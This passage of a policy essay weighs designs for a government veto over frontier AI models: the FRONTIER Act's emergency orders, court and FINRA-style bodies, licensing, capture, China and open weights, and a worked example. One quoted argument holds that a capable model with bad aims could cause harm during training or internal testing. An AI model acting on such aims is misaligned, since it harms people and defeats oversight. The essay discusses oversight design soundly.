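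That wording could lead to disputes. Suppose tests suggest that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but the work would take a year. The government could argue that the risk already exists, while the company could argue that harm a year away is not imminent. If a court agreed with the company, the Secretary could stop very few models based on test results alone.

The bill would also stop other federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This would prevent a repeat of June 2026 only if the government gave that reason. An official who instead cited the diversion of technology to a foreign army might still be able to use export controls.

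The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the bill the strongest set of federal AI rules proposed so far. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that it was waiting for a hearing in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which Obernolte hoped would take place in November. Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

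### Could a court or an industry body hold the veto?

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the American advocacy group ARI, would require the government to go to court to halt a model's development, internal deployment or use. An official could not stop a model on her own, which would protect companies against a politically motivated order. But a judge would need time to understand the evidence, which an emergency may not allow.

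Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. The firms it regulates fund it through fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it. FINRA can suspend a firm or expel it from the industry.

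Brokers obey FINRA because federal law generally requires them to join. An AI body could hold an external veto if the law made membership compulsory and the government supervised the body. If membership were voluntary, a company facing a refusal could leave, so the body would have only an internal veto. Funding the body through fees would let it pay for skilled staff without depending on Congress each year, but the companies would have a reason to keep the fees low, which would limit the staff.

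| Proposal | Who could stop a model? | On what ground? | Does the power reach internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | The government, after an independent assessment | Significant risk of catastrophic harm in one of four areas | The power concerns deployment |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, and development too |
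| ARI's blueprint, August 2026 | A court, at the government's request | Serious threat to the public that other measures have failed to prevent | Yes, and development too |
| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | The government | Failed safety tests, or capabilities that outrun safety measures | Yes, and training too |

### What does approval regulation need in order to work?

Carpenter and Ezell's doubts about approval regulation for frontier AI, in *An FDA for AI?*, go beyond the difficulty of recalling published weights.

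One difficulty is defining the product being approved, because a company can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or publish its weights, whereas a drug remains the same molecule after approval. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by extending emergency orders to modified versions of a model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. An approval would need a similar rule, or a company could get permission for one version and sell another.

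The experiments also need an agreed outcome. A drug trial can count heart attacks, but no equivalent trial can count losses of control over an AI system. Carpenter and Ezell stress that people disagree about what harms AI would cause as well as how likely they are. A licensing agency might therefore approve a model because it passed tests for the dangers people had thought of, even if it posed others.

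Responsibility is also harder to assign for AI than for drugs. A drug company makes the product and seeks the licence, but one company may train a model, a second may add software that lets it act on its own, and a third may sell the result. Harm can also spread from one user to people who never chose to use the model, and a warning label does little for them.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work. They suggest that regulators could learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods. The reviews in the FRONTIER Act would produce some of that experience. The risk in starting with reviews is that a dangerous model may arrive before the tests are good enough to support a licence.

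### Would models wait in a queue?

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who defended the shutdown of Fable 5, calls the idea of a body that tests and approves models a "DMV for AI". The Department of Motor Vehicles issues driving licences in many American states and is notorious for its queues. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes Sacks arguing that models would have to wait for tests, that the FDA and the FAA take years to approve products, and that China would win the race in the meantime.

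The comparison with drugs is partly unfair, because companies spend most of those years on their own trials. Amodei puts the whole process for a typical drug at seven to eight years, of which the FDA's standard review takes about ten months. Even ten months would be far too long for an AI model. Amodei also warns in the June essay that AI will discover so many drugs that they will overwhelm the agencies that approve medicines. He would have to explain why an agency for AI models could cope with a similar surge.

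Whether a queue forms depends largely on how many models need approval and how many people review them. If five companies each submitted four models a year and each review took a team six weeks, two teams could finish about 17 of the 20 reviews, and the backlog would grow by almost three models a year. Three teams could finish 26, which would leave some spare time for when several launches came together. With so few companies above the proposed thresholds, paying for a third team would be a minor expense, but finding people to staff it would be harder.

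### Would the largest companies control the regulator?

Sacks also accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency that regulates it. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a similar objection to Amodei's November essay. Freedom Bunker reports his argument that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and then shut newcomers out.

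The financial thresholds are the main answer to the concern that large AI companies want regulation to gain an advantage over smaller ones. A start-up with $20 million in revenue and a small research budget would have no obligations under Anthropic's framework, while its larger rivals would bear the costs of complying. If the start-up grew quickly, it would eventually have to comply, but by then it could afford to. President Trump unintentionally offered another answer when he asked whether an industry's leaders had ever before called for regulation that could bankrupt them. If the rules are that severe, companies are unlikely to support them to gain an advantage.

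Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could raise but not lower the thresholds of computing power and money that bring a developer under the law. As training becomes more efficient, a smaller company may be able to build a dangerous model with fewer than the 10²⁶ operations in the bill's definition of a frontier model. It would then fall outside the rules, including the emergency power.

Verifiers could also be captured, since each company would choose its own and a verifier that wanted more business would have a reason to be lenient. The bill counters this by requiring the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models it has assessed turn out to be inadequately safe, unless it had warned about the failure and recommended an adequate fix. This penalty is severe, but it comes after the failure. The bill also shields verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of wilful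 misconduct, which removes another reason to be strict.

### Could a government misuse the power?

Le Pogam also objects that a regulator with a kill switch becomes the single point of failure, and that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but does not discuss how to make officials trustworthy. The shutdown of Fable 5 lends this worry some support, because Anthropic was in a political dispute with the administration at the time.

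The shutdown also shows why having no AI law doesn't protect companies. The government used a power that came with no published standard, hearing or time limit, all of which a law can supply. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to send every order to Congress within three days, publish final orders with their reasons, and show the company the evidence. An official who wanted to punish a company could still invent a danger, but would have to defend the claim to people outside the department.

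These protections have gaps. The Secretary appoints both the Under Secretary and the officer who may conduct the hearing, and can overrule the Under Secretary's advice. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. An administration could therefore keep a model off the market for up to 45 days, which could ruin a launch, and then let the order lapse without defending it before a judge. A quick preliminary court hearing would reduce this risk and still let the government act first in an emergency.

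### Do governments know enough to decide?

In the June essay, Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. A company's engineers know far more about its model than any official does, and they usually earn more, so much of the real authority could stay with the company.

Both Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act would address this problem with private testing firms, which can pay higher salaries and work for several governments. The government would still need enough experts to judge the firms' work, as the FAA learned when it relied on Boeing's employees.

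The private testers are short of resources as well. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that a single zero-day, a software flaw that its maker doesn't know about, can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Testers would need such flaws to find out what a model can do with them, but they would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A licensing law that didn't pay for such tests would create an approval requirement backed by very little testing.

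An outside body needs access to company information as much as it needs money. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. It recommends auditing the whole company, including its security and how it makes safety decisions, because a test of one model can't reveal whether managers ignore bad results. A company can refuse this access to a voluntary auditor, but an agency could make it a condition of approval.

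### What about China and open-weight models?

An American veto would not bind a Chinese company training a model in China. Trump has argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China could catch up, and Sacks thinks licensing would let China win the AI race.

Amodei's waiting period could reduce the American lead over China. He writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If the wait set the Americans back 60 to 90 days with each new generation of models and the Chinese companies never waited, the lead would disappear after two to six generations. This is a worst case, because a company could still sell the new model during the wait and use older models for research. Time spent on security could also slow Chinese rivals if it prevented them from stealing an American model.

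Amodei responds that the United States should first lengthen its lead over China. InfoCom reports that he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese companies' remote access to data centres, and take stronger measures against distillation. A longer lead would give American companies more time to be careful. The argument fails if China evades the controls or learns to do without American chips, and no domestic approval rule can prevent either.

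Open-weight models also weaken a veto. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates, and anyone who knowingly acts with them, but not an unconnected person who had already downloaded the weights. Even a refusal before publication works only on developers within the government's reach. If foreign developers publish equally dangerous weights, refusing an American company permission would protect the public very little. If the American model is well ahead, a refusal would delay the danger until others caught up, and defenders could use that time to repair their systems.

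### Would a gate at release come too late?

After the attack on Hugging Face, Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote in a post that Axios quotes that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He argued that a capable model with bad aims will already do harm during training or the company's own tests.

The most direct answer to this objection is Helen Toner's proposal to assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter. A quarterly assessment isn't tied to a launch date, so assessors can take an extra week over a difficult question without the company losing its place in the market. It would also cover a model that the company intended to keep for its own researchers.

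To have a veto, the examiners would need a way to act on their assessment, such as an order restricting internal use until the company fixed a fault. They would also need prompt reports between visits, because models can change a great deal in three months. Reports under the FRONTIER Act would come every six months, less often than Toner's, but verifiers would have to send an extra report within a week if new evidence overturned their earlier conclusions, and the Under Secretary could demand another assessment at any time. OpenAI's two ignored warnings of June and July 2026 came ten days apart, so someone would have had to report the first almost immediately for examiners to act before the second.

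### One ambiguous model under three designs

An invented case shows why the design of a veto matters. A company tells an agency on day 0 that it wants to release a hosted model on day 30. The company has tested whether the model helps novices plan work with a dangerous virus. Of 30 people who used the model, 9 completed the task, compared with 5 of 30 who worked without it. If the model gave no help, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favour of its users nearly one time in five. A trial with ten times as many people began on day 0 and will finish on day 56.

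| | Prior licence | Right to object within 30 days | Emergency recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens on day 30? | The release waits | The release goes ahead unless the agency has objected | The release goes ahead |
| Who has to prove something? | The company | The agency, unless missing evidence is a ground for objecting | The agency |
| If the trial shows danger on day 56 | The public has never used the model | The public has used it for 26 days, unless the agency objected | The public has used it for 26 days |
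| If the trial shows no danger | 26 days lost | 26 days lost if the agency objected | No days lost |

A result of 9 against 5 does not establish that the model is safe or that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. If a licence is required before release, the agency can therefore wait. If the agency has a recall power like the one in the FRONTIER Act, it has to let the release go ahead.

Whether an agency with a right to object could delay the release depends on what counts as a reason to object. If the agency must show that the model is dangerous, the early result is too weak and the release goes ahead. If it may object because an important test is unfinished, it can hold the model until day 56, much as a licensing agency would. Unlike under licensing, however, the model is released without a decision if the agency misses the deadline, which may happen if it has too few staff.

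If the agency thinks there is a 10 per cent chance the model is dangerous, waiting has a 90 per cent chance of delaying a safe model for 26 days and a 10 per cent chance of preventing 26 days of exposure to a dangerous one. Waiting is worthwhile if the exposure would do more than nine times as much harm as the delay. If the delay would cost $100 million, the exposure would have to cost more than $900 million on average. If the company planned to publish the weights, the exposure would not end on day 56, and the case for waiting would be much stronger.

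A recall would also be harder to carry out than a refusal. By day 56, customers would have built the model into their products, and they would complain to the agency and Congress. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order followed by one final order could keep the model offline for 135 days.

In all three designs, the process starts when the company announces a release, although its engineers may have been using the model for months. If examiners on a quarterly visit had seen the model 40 days before the announcement and ordered the larger trial then, the result would have arrived on day 16, two weeks before the planned launch.
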